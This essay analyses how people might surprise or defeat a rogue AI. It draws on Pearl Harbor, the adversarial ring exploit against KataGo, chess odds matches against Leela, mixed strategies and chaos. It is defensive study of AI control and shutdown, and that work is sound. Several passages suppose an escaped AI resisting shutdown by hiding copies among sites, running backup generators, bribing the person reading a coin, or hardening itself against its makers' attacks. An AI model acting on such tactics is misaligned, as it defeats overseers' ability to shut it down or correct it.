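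Before Pearl Harbor, American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win, as History News Network recounts. They were right that Japan couldn't win, but an American embargo had cut off most of its oil, and Japan's leaders thought giving up their conquests would be worse than risking war.

General Douglas MacArthur's staff made a similar mistake in Korea in 1950. According to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, they thought Chinese intervention was possible but irrational, and continued to think so while it was happening. Terry O'Rourke, in *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a review of two books, blames this partly on deterrence. A government that relies on deterrence expects a rational enemy to see that attacking would be crazy. When the enemy starts preparing to attack, officials tend to explain the preparations away.

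Japan was the weaker side in 1941, and it gained from the fact that attacking looked irrational. People might gain in the same way against an AI. It might assume that no government would wreck its own electricity grid or destroy most of its country's computers, and so fail to prepare for either. This is one of the better historical arguments for human success, because it doesn't require people to be cleverer than the AI.

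An attack may look irrational because it is a bad idea. American planners expected Japan to lose a war, so they doubted that it would attack, and Japan did lose. A government that destroyed its own power grid to surprise an AI would also have to survive without electricity, perhaps for longer than the AI. Such a plan is useful only if it looks worse to the AI than it really is, so the planners must know something about their own tolerance for hardship that the AI doesn't.

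Mirror-imaging is probably a greater danger for the human side. People predicting an AI's next move will often ask what they would do in its place. But a person has only one body, gets tired, and may hesitate to abandon a home, whereas an AI might readily shut down most of its copies to save one. Officials who expected it to defend its largest data centre, as a general would defend a capital, could lose the contest even if they captured the centre.

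### Assuming that your move is the last

The physicist Sidney Drell, who advised the American government on nuclear weapons, warned against "the fallacy of the last move", which is planning an action that would defeat the enemy as it is now and forgetting that the enemy will respond. The writer who interviewed him recalls the phrase in The Last Word on Nothing's *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!* (2025). The earliest use she could find was in a 1969 article on missile defence by Herbert York, another physicist who worked on weapons policy.

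York's example was a Soviet system for stopping American missiles. The Americans responded by putting many warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union then did the same. Drell contrasted missile defence with landing on the moon, which was hard but purely technical because the moon couldn't put out decoys, turn off its lights or run away.

This comparison helps in thinking about an off-switch. Turning off an ordinary computer is like landing on the moon, because neither the computer nor the moon acts to prevent it. Engineers can make the switch faster and more reliable, test it, and expect it to work the same way next time. A rogue AI could respond to each improvement, so any test it knows about gives it a chance to prepare.

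A surprise attack seems to escape the fallacy because it is meant to leave the enemy no time to reply. The attacker does have the last move if the attack destroys everything the enemy could reply with, and attackers often expect that it will, according to War on the Rocks. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, it planned to destroy the Soviet army and win within a few months. It achieved surprise and took millions of prisoners, but Soviet troops were in Berlin four years later.

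Japan also lost the war it began with a surprise attack. North Korea captured Seoul within days of attacking in June 1950, but by October it had lost its own capital. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, and within three weeks Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal and were advancing towards Damascus. These cases lead James Wirtz to ask, in *Theory of Surprise*, how a surprise can succeed spectacularly and still end in disaster for the side that achieved it.

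Some surprise attacks do decide a war. In June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in one morning and won the war in six days. Egypt kept its aircraft at a limited number of known airfields and had nothing that could quickly replace them. The Soviet Union, when Germany surprised it in 1941, had land to retreat into, factories it could move east and millions more men to call up.

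How much of the target a first strike can reach matters more than how surprised the victim is. A well-timed attack might destroy a rogue AI that depends on a few known data centres, much as Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in 1967. If the AI has spread to unknown machines, it is more like the Soviet Union in 1941. A surprise attack could do great damage and still leave people facing an opponent that now knows they are trying to destroy it.

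### From human opponents to an AI

Pearl Harbor shows that a weaker side can surprise a stronger one. The United States was stronger in factories, oil and ships, but its admirals weren't more intelligent than Yamamoto. The attack is therefore evidence that greater resources don't guarantee foresight, so an AI with a lot of computers wouldn't necessarily foresee everything. It doesn't show what happens when one side thinks much better than the other.

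Some causes of the American failure might not affect an AI. A single system could hold all the intelligence at once, without agencies that keep secrets from each other, and it wouldn't need to persuade a sceptical president before acting. But an AI made up of many agents could have similar problems if the agents shared information badly or had to agree on a response. Ambiguous evidence would affect any AI, however it was organised.

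The laboratory games are better evidence about the people planning against an AI than about the AI. They show that people often stop after a step or two of reasoning and forget to ask why an opponent is letting them succeed. Human planners will bring these habits to a contest with an AI. Researchers can test separately whether AI systems have similar habits by having them play such games.

A person's willingness to think ahead can change. In one game that Camerer and colleagues analysed, the estimated number of steps of reasoning roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4. They also report that people sometimes take more steps when asked to predict what the others will do. Before approving a plan, planners could therefore write down the AI's best reply and their own answer to it. This would catch obvious mistakes, such as assuming that the AI has no copies, but only for replies the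 planners can imagine.

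## Humans against superhuman programs in Go and chess

### Move 78

Unlike the wars, games against computers can show how people fare against an opponent that thinks far better than they do. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go professional with 18 world titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. He had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 but lost the first three games.

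In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. At move 78 of the fourth game, Lee placed a stone near the centre. Google, using AlphaGo's data, put the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. WFDD's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores Win Against Computer* explains that AlphaGo misread the move, overestimated its chances of winning and replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that the mistake came at move 79 and that AlphaGo did not detect it until move 87. The program never recovered, and it resigned. Lee lost the fifth game and the match, 4–1.

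Move 78 was a complete surprise. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo has one neural network that suggests moves and another that predicts the winner. When the program looks ahead, it mostly examines moves that the first network rates as likely, so it had probably done very little analysis of replies to move 78.

Lee had to find a strong move that AlphaGo rated as very unlikely. More than 280 points on the board were still empty, and most of them would have been poor choices that AlphaGo also rated as very unlikely. A player who picked among them at random would only have lost sooner.

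David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said afterwards that the holes in the program's knowledge are hard to locate because it improves by playing itself. beSUCCESS quotes him as saying that internal tests alone rarely reveal them, and that the team came to Korea because it needed a creative genius to help. The programmers weren't good enough at Go to find the holes themselves.

Lee found one, but it took him four games. If he had played only one game, he would probably have lost.

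### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used a computer to look for such holes in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

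KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and when it looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent would choose moves as it does. This is mirror-imaging, though the assumption is accurate when the opponent is another KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, without this assumption. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

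The adversary first won by exploiting the rules for ending and scoring a game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass when KataGo's own evaluation put it more than 100 points ahead. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, which KataGo was set to follow, it was actually behind, so the adversary passed too and won. Finding this trick took only about 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the trick stopped working once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained the adversary again.

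This time the adversary found a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits, which takes a good home computer more than an hour per move. The adversary used 600 visits, so KataGo was searching about 17,000 times as much in those 50 games.

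Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, though a later study by some of the same researchers put the figure at 10 per cent. The training would have taken about six years on a single graphics processor of the kind they used as their unit of measurement.

The adversary is bad at Go, even though it can beat KataGo, which can beat any professional in ordinary play. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, it ranked at around 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

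### The ring

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills its last liberty, which is an empty point next to the group. Strong players therefore count liberties constantly, and KataGo seems to miscount them when a large group forms a ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested why in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explanation of the research for general readers. In KataGo's network, information about one point can reach distant points only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. If people stand in a line and each tells the next how many liberties they have heard about so far, plus any of their own, the last person gets the correct total. In a circle, though, the count can come back round to people already included in it, and the same liberties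 get counted twice. A ring of stones would then appear safer than it is.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the rest of the fight much the same, KataGo judged the position correctly. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so a method that fails only on rings would have worked almost every time in training. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this was the main explanation.

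KataGo detects the danger extremely late, typically estimating its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often until one move before it loses the ring. More search doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and went back to the last position in each that it could still have won. Given a billion visits to choose a move from there, KataGo chose a losing move in all five games.

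### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the same strategy without computer help during play. He would build a small group with just enough room to survive in an area the program was claiming. After the program surrounded the group, he would loosely surround the program's stones and take away their liberties one at a time. The program often played elsewhere instead of defending them.

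*Human games*, on the project's website, lists his results. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by somebody else and the strongest program then playing on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead so large that a top professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, he won six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits.

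The adversary did much worse against Leela Zero, winning only about 6 per cent of its games. Leela Zero used more search against the adversary than against Pelrine, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. The adversary had never played Leela Zero before and kept predicting its moves as if it were KataGo, whereas Pelrine understood the idea behind the trick and could adapt it to a new opponent.

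A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that a computer had beaten KataGo, since people were only executing a strategy that a computationally intensive search had found. The post's writer replied that if you studied Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and then beat him with what it found, you would still have beaten him. Who deserves the credit doesn't matter in a contest with a rogue AI, because people would presumably use every tool they had. But KataGo's history suggests that they might need those tools, because enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied the program for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness.

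### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu's team began training KataGo on some games that started from positions with rings. These made up only 0.08 per cent of its training games at first, but this training was enough to stop the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo. It learned a slightly different way of making rings and won 47 per cent of its games against that version at 4,096 visits.

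Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem. They trained new adversaries against two later versions of KataGo, which had practised on rings for longer. They also trained their own version of KataGo in nine rounds. In each round, an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo learned to stop it. After the last round, the adversary looked once more for a way to win.

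| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |

All these attacks used rings. The May 2024 version had more training than the December 2023 one, and Wu had added positions from the newest attacks, yet it lost more often. The two versions faced different adversaries, so we can't conclude that the extra training did harm, but the training clearly hadn't solved the problem.

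Another adversary won without a ring, by getting the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rules then prevented it from taking a stone back. This trick won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, already enough to play well above human level, but worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues also tested Wu's explanation. They trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The program was about as strong as a top professional, or somewhat stronger with its heaviest search. An adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games at that setting, again by making rings. Passing information between neighbours therefore can't be the whole cause. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in training to matter,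 fits the new result better. A program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent who makes them on purpose.

The transformer program became both better at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary as it trained. This is evidence against the hope that such weaknesses disappear by themselves as a system becomes more capable.

The defences did help somewhat. One adversary, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, learning to stop the attacks also took only about one-eighteenth as much computing as finding them. But stopping one attack didn't protect against similar ones. Humans can respond to every ring in the same way, by capturing the small group inside before losing the stones around it. An amateur can do this virtually every time, but KataGo seems to learn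 each kind of ring almost separately.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the exploit on any KataGo version newer than May 2024, so it isn't clear whether it still works in 2026. KataGo has since gained support for transformers, but the vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone would fix the weakness. More training with rings might have fixed it by now. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind could eventually mean that exploiting KataGo takes too many resources to be practical.

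### What the exploit says about surprise

KataGo shows that a program can have superhuman average skill and still have a blind spot that a beginner wouldn't have. An efficient player, in Arbital's sense, would never choose a move when a human could easily see a better one. KataGo chooses such moves with a large part of the board at stake, and an opponent can make it do so in game after game.

The exploit also needs no secrecy. Pelrine prepared it over dozens of moves, with every stone in full view, and the program still misjudged the position. In *Colossus*, by contrast, Forbin's plot fails because the computer can watch the missiles. People who knew of a similar blind spot in a rogue AI could let it observe most of their preparations.

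Humans would have to find the blind spot first, and the conditions for finding KataGo's were unusually good. The researchers had a copy of the program that played whenever they ran it and retained nothing from earlier games. Their adversary program could lose any number of games without consequence and could query KataGo's network on any position. Even so, it made little progress for the equivalent of several hundred days on one processor before it suddenly found a method that worked against heavy search.

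A rogue AI in the real world would offer none of this, and any failed attempt would warn it. If it learned from the attempt, it might deal with that weakness as thoroughly as KataGo dealt with the original adversary.

The most promising way around this is to practise on a copy. A company whose AI escaped would probably still have the model. It could run a copy on isolated machines, look for situations in which the copy blundered, and use the best of these against the original. People could then fail thousands of times in private, and only the final attempt would have to be a surprise.

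This works only if the copy still resembles the escaped AI. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones, so an AI that kept learning after its escape could lose a weakness it had never detected. But programs from several teams misjudged rings of stones. A weakness that comes from a shared training method might survive much further learning.

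The copy must also be tested under realistic conditions. Every game of Go has the same board and rules, so a trick that works in the laboratory also works on KGS. A shutdown involves particular buildings, networks and people, and the company would have to simulate them well enough that the real AI would make the same mistakes as the copy. The copy might also behave differently if it suspected that it was in a simulation.

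Finally, the escaped AI could do the same research on itself. It would know that its makers had a copy, and with enough computing power it could train its own adversaries and fix the weaknesses they exposed. KataGo can't decide to do this or read a paper about its weaknesses. A general AI might be able to do both, but the nine rounds of attack and defence show that even a deliberate search for weaknesses can leave the largest one open.

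### Starting a queen ahead

Lee and Pelrine won because the program got something wrong. Shin Jin-seo, a leading South Korean professional, recently beat KataGo in two games out of three by starting with a two-stone advantage, apparently without using the ring trick. Chess players have tested such head starts far more often. The stronger side gives odds by starting without one or more of its pieces.

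Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play at odds on the website Lichess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, hosts these versions on his home computers. He also wrote most of the reports on their results, so he isn't a neutral observer, but others can check the games online.

Chess ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a point. A grandmaster is usually rated at least 2500, and the world's best players are around 2800. A time control of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

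The group results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the score against Jeffery Xiong comes from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world.

| Leela starts without | Time | Human side | Points, Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|
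| A knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | 90+30 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at fast chess | 14–20 |
| A queen | Bullet, usually about a minute each | Hikaru Nakamura | Level |

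Nakamura lost to Leela by five points over 14 games, although he began each game a rook ahead and had White in eight of them. A decent club player who began a rook ahead of Nakamura would expect to beat him. Weaker players do even worse against Leela when it gives up only a knight. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler counted the results from a month of such games, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. Leela scored 505 out of 551 in blitz (games of a few minutes each) and 57 out of 61 in longer rapid games. Blass, in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, found one player who had lost 216 games at these odds, drawn four and won one.

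Humans can beat a superhuman chess program if they get a large enough head start. In 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game series in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when each side had three minutes and no added time. The organisers then added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, but Xiong won by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. He said it helped that he had played many fast games against the version that starts without a queen.

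### How material makes up for foresight

A human who is a rook ahead doesn't need to surprise Leela. The standard method is to exchange pieces until so few remain that the extra rook decides the game. This plan is predictable from the first move, but Leela can't stop it if the human plays accurately. The exchanges also leave fewer possible moves, so Leela's ability to look further ahead matters less.

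Leela does the opposite. Sadler explains that in odds games, playing the best moves matters less than keeping up the tension, and that the program may even give up another pawn or two to make the position more difficult. In the Jerusalem games, players who lost to Leela mostly did so in complicated fights, where they overlooked something a master could usually have found with enough time. By Lichess's accuracy measure, nobody beat Leela with less than 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

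This suggests that if people still control most of the power stations, factories and computers when a conflict begins, they may do better with a simple, heavy-handed plan that the AI expects than with an ingenious one that it might not. The plan should limit what can happen next. For example, disconnecting whole regions from the internet might leave the AI with fewer useful responses than a clever attack on one data centre would.

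The time control matters nearly as much as the material odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. Anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game is therefore evenly matched with it at some faster speed. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman thought that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would be about right for Nakamura. Another forum member doubted it, because Nakamura would have to play about 338 rating points better than he did in his 14–2 defeat.

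The Jerusalem tournament gives Kaufman some support. Players there had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once. Kaufman estimates that strong humans play about 600 points better at rook odds at this pace than at 3+2. In slow games against Leela, he expects an even match for an international master rated about 2400 with rook odds, or a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with knight odds. The knight estimate is weaker because it rests partly on just two slow games, both of which Leela won.

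An advantage that would be enough in a conflict lasting months might therefore be too small in one lasting an afternoon. This is a problem for plans that depend on speed, because a sudden strike gives the AI less time to reply but also forces people to decide at blitz pace. They can reduce the problem by making most of those decisions beforehand, as long as the AI doesn't do something they failed to consider.

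### Where the chessboard misleads

In chess, players can add material only by promoting a pawn. An AI that began with few resources could try to earn money to buy more, or persuade some of its opponents to change sides. If it could also choose when the conflict began, it would have good reason to wait until it had made up its disadvantage. Leela has no such choice, because the human's head start is agreed before the first move.

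The human player also controls every piece on one side. In reality, people's advantage in resources is divided among companies, governments and individuals with different interests, some of whom may not believe that there is a conflict and would have to be persuaded.

Some differences between these matches and a real conflict favour people. Leela sees the whole board and its moves always succeed, but an AI acting in the world wouldn't see everything, and some of its actions would fail. The players in these matches also get no help. A grandmaster with an ordinary chess program and an extra rook would beat Leela easily, and people facing a rogue AI might have AI tools too.

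A head start also helps people less as programs learn to play against them. In 2020, the Dutch grandmaster Jorden van Foreest beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, by two games to one when it started two pawns down. Six years later, he made no headway in three games against Leela at odds of a queen for a knight. The later games were much faster, which explains part of the difference. But Stockfish normally assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so in a lost position it has little basis for preferring one losing move to another. The volunteers trained and adjusted Leela's odds versions to choose moves that people find hard to answer. They improved its results mainly by giving it a better model of its opponent, and an AI that started a conflict from a weak position could gain in the same way by studying us.

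## Limits on any predictor: random choice and chaotic systems

Leela's odds versions improved because volunteers gave them a better model of the human player. Such a model cannot predict what a person will do if they decide by tossing a coin. Some natural processes, such as the weather, are also impossible to predict for long. Random choices and chaotic processes limit what any opponent can predict, including a superintelligence, but they help the weaker side only in some kinds of conflict.

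### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal the coins together. The guesser wins a point if the coins match, and the hider wins a point if they differ.

Suppose a person secretly chooses heads or tails and an AI guesses which, with the loser of each round giving the winner one point. If the person chooses heads with probability *p* and the AI guesses heads with probability *q*, the AI gains an average of (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) points a round. If the person chooses by flipping a fair coin, *p* is one-half, so the AI's average gain is zero whatever it guesses. A person who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points a round to an AI that knows this and always guesses heads.

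Tossing the coin is an example of a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, so that nobody can predict which action will be chosen. The AI may know that the person is using a coin, and why, but it can't work out the result of this particular toss by thinking about the person.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this general kind has a similar guarantee. His minimax theorem covers games between two players in which each has a finite list of options and one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value, *v*. One player has a mixed strategy that averages at least *v* whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that holds the first player to *v*. If *E*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average result when the two sides use mixed strategies *x* and *y*, then

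max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *E*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>*y*</sub> max<sub>*x*</sub> *E*(*x*, *y*) = *v*

On the left, the first player announces the probabilities before the opponent chooses, and on the right the opponent announces first. The two sides are equal, so a player who has found the optimal probabilities loses nothing by revealing them.

In an invented example, officials can cut a rogue AI's power on Tuesday or Thursday night, and the AI can run backup generators on only one of those nights. The cut works 90 per cent of the time on Tuesday and 60 per cent on Thursday if the generators are off, but never if they are running. Officials who pick the better night will choose Tuesday, and an AI that can follow their reasoning will run the generators that night.

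If they roll a ten-sided die instead, and choose Tuesday on four of its faces and Thursday on the other six, they succeed 36 per cent of the time whichever night the AI protects. They should choose the better night less often, because the AI has more reason to protect it. A more intelligent AI couldn't reduce their chances below 36 per cent, but an AI with enough fuel for both nights would reduce their chances to zero.

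Someone who tosses a fair coin averages zero even against a careless opponent, and so gives up the points that a good guesser would win. *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* (2025) describes this kind of play as "in some sense a worst case", since a player who makes mistakes may be exploitable. Random choice therefore suits a side that expects its opponent to out-think it.

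### People without a coin

People are bad at making random choices in their heads. In 1937, the Zenith Radio Company sponsored a radio programme that tested listeners for telepathy. A panel in Chicago concentrated on a random sequence, such as five choices of black or white, and listeners posted their guesses. The majority was right so often that the company claimed the odds against coincidence were enormous.

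Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist working on the programme, found that he could predict the guesses. The journalist William Poundstone explains in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* that the sequences were random, but listeners kept sending in the same few patterns. When a sequence matched a popular pattern, the audience seemed telepathic. Goodfellow then asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to invent a sequence of five heads or tails, and 78 per cent started with heads. A guesser who knew only this would gain an average of 0.56 points in the first round of matching pennies against people like these.

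In the early 1950s, two researchers at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory, built machines that learned each player's habits. David Hagelbarger built the first, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler one. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon as writing that his machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In a story by Edgar Allan Poe, a schoolboy wins at this game by studying his opponents.

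Shannon's machine tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds, and whether he had changed his choice between them. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) lists the eight possible situations from Shannon's memo. For each situation, the machine recorded whether the player then repeated his choice or switched. If he had done the same thing the last two times the situation arose, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random. This took 16 bits of memory, according to the South China Morning Post.

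Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or about 53 per cent. Luck alone would almost never produce even this small edge over so many plays. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory and Bayesian learning* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the machine's result and describes a newer program that beat 27 of 30 volunteers. The newer program uses level-k reasoning, starting from a level-0 player who expects the opponent to repeat the last choice. With only two choices, the best replies repeat every four levels, so somebody who thinks four steps further ahead makes the same choice. The program estimates which level the player is using and how winning or losing changes it.

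A machine that predicts people can be predictable itself. Anyone who knew the rule Shannon's machine followed could set up a pattern twice and break it the third time. Shannon was the only person tested who could beat the machine, according to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014). When it played Hagelbarger's machine, it won about 55 to 45, although it had only about half as many relays. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) recreated both in software and got almost the same score over games of 100 plays. The simpler machine was the better predictor here, which is mildly encouraging for a weaker side that has studied its opponent.

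These machines need dozens of rounds to learn a player's habits, but a secret power cut happens only once. Goodfellow's method is more worrying for human planners because he predicted strangers' choices from what other people had done, without any earlier rounds with those strangers. An AI trained on human writing would have far more material of that kind. Officials who wanted an unpredictable date should therefore use dice, even if they felt sure they could pick one at random themselves.

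### Ten copies among a hundred sites

A stronger opponent can also choose at random. Suppose an AI hides 10 copies of itself at random among 100 sites, with no more than one copy at each. People know the list of sites but not which ones hold a copy. They strike some of the sites at once, and win only if they destroy every copy. The numbers are illustrative.

If people strike 50 of the 100 sites, the chance that they hit all 10 copies is C(50,10)/C(100,10), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are about 10 billion ways to place the copies within the 50 sites and about 17 trillion ways to place them among all 100, so the chance of success is about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of sites and copies.

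| Sites struck | One hidden copy | Two hidden copies | Ten hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 0.06% |
| 90 | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| 95 | 95% | 90% | 58% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

In this example, a strike fails if even one copy survives. When there are ten copies, a strike on 90 of the 100 sites leaves one copy on average and fails about two times in three.

The AI in this example has guarded against this class of attacks without predicting anything. The attack surprises it completely, but the odds of success are the same as if people had published the date, as long as the AI wouldn't have responded to the announcement by moving or adding copies.

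People could also choose at random, drawing their 50 sites by lottery. No placement of the copies would then reduce their chance of success below 0.06 per cent. This is the value of the game, and neither side can improve on it by outguessing the other. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that each player can secure the value, but the value may be poor for one of them. With one hidden copy, the same lottery would give people an even chance.

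The theorem also applies only to the moves the game allows. *What writing a failed rock paper scissors program taught me* describes a contest with a separate bracket for programs that tried to cheat. One of the winners split itself into several processes, had each play a different move, and shut down those that lost. No mixed strategy protects against an opponent that can do this. Similarly, tossing a coin doesn't protect humans from an AI that can bribe the person who reads the coin.

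### Twelve bounces

Coins and dice make a choice unpredictable when people agree to let chance decide. Many natural systems are unpredictable without such an agreement because they are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about them grow exponentially with time. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast these uncertainties grow in a simplified pinball machine.

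The machine has three round disks at the corners of a triangle, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, separated by gaps *L* of 5 cm. The ball moves without friction at a constant speed. If two balls head for a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart, they hit its curved surface at points that face in slightly different directions, with an angle of at least *d*/*R* between those directions. The bounce doubles this angle, so by the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is five times the original distance.

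An atom is about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres wide. If the ball's starting position is uncertain by that much, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk might miss it. Nobody can fix the starting position much more precisely than an atom's width, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball's path between the disks for more than 12 bounces.

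Better instruments extend a prediction only a little. Someone who measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more finely, to the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine bounces. An AI might have far better cameras than its opponents and still predict only a little further ahead.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the argument more widely. They argue that even a superintelligence with as much thinking power as the laws of physics allow would face low limits on its performance at some tasks. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for that time of year.

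Heninger and Johnson also think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. Individual neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and Heninger and Johnson admit that nobody yet knows how much this affects a whole person's behaviour.

If they are right, some stories about AI become less believable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events no human could understand. Each conversation in the chain would have to go as the AI had calculated, and small errors could grow at every step, as they do between the disks.

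### Acting without a forecast

Heninger and Johnson's articles drew many objections on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* mainly object that its calculation is about prediction, while its conclusion is about skill. One commenter quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professional pinball players can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by their own fatigue.

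Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, wait, and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. They rarely need to predict where it will be after 12 bounces because they keep it away from the disks. An AI could likewise prefer plans that don't depend on chaotic details, such as changes in tone of voice.

An agent can also measure again and correct its course. Suppose a player could locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back onto its path just as precisely. The error at the next disk would usually be about half a millimetre, and it would be no larger after a thousand bounces than after one. Engineers do something similar in experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a very unstable gas in place. According to the same discussion, fast control can make up for poor prediction, and the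 controllers needn't be very intelligent.

Sometimes people can cope with a chaotic system without controlling it. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that people deal with weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes, such as by fitting a thermostat. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details aren't, though in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. An AI could prepare for a loss of power knowing only that governments may try to switch it off at some point.

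The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if living in a chaotic world made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, but they can. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would do little better than us would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which would be hard to reconcile with the progress that most people expect from human science.

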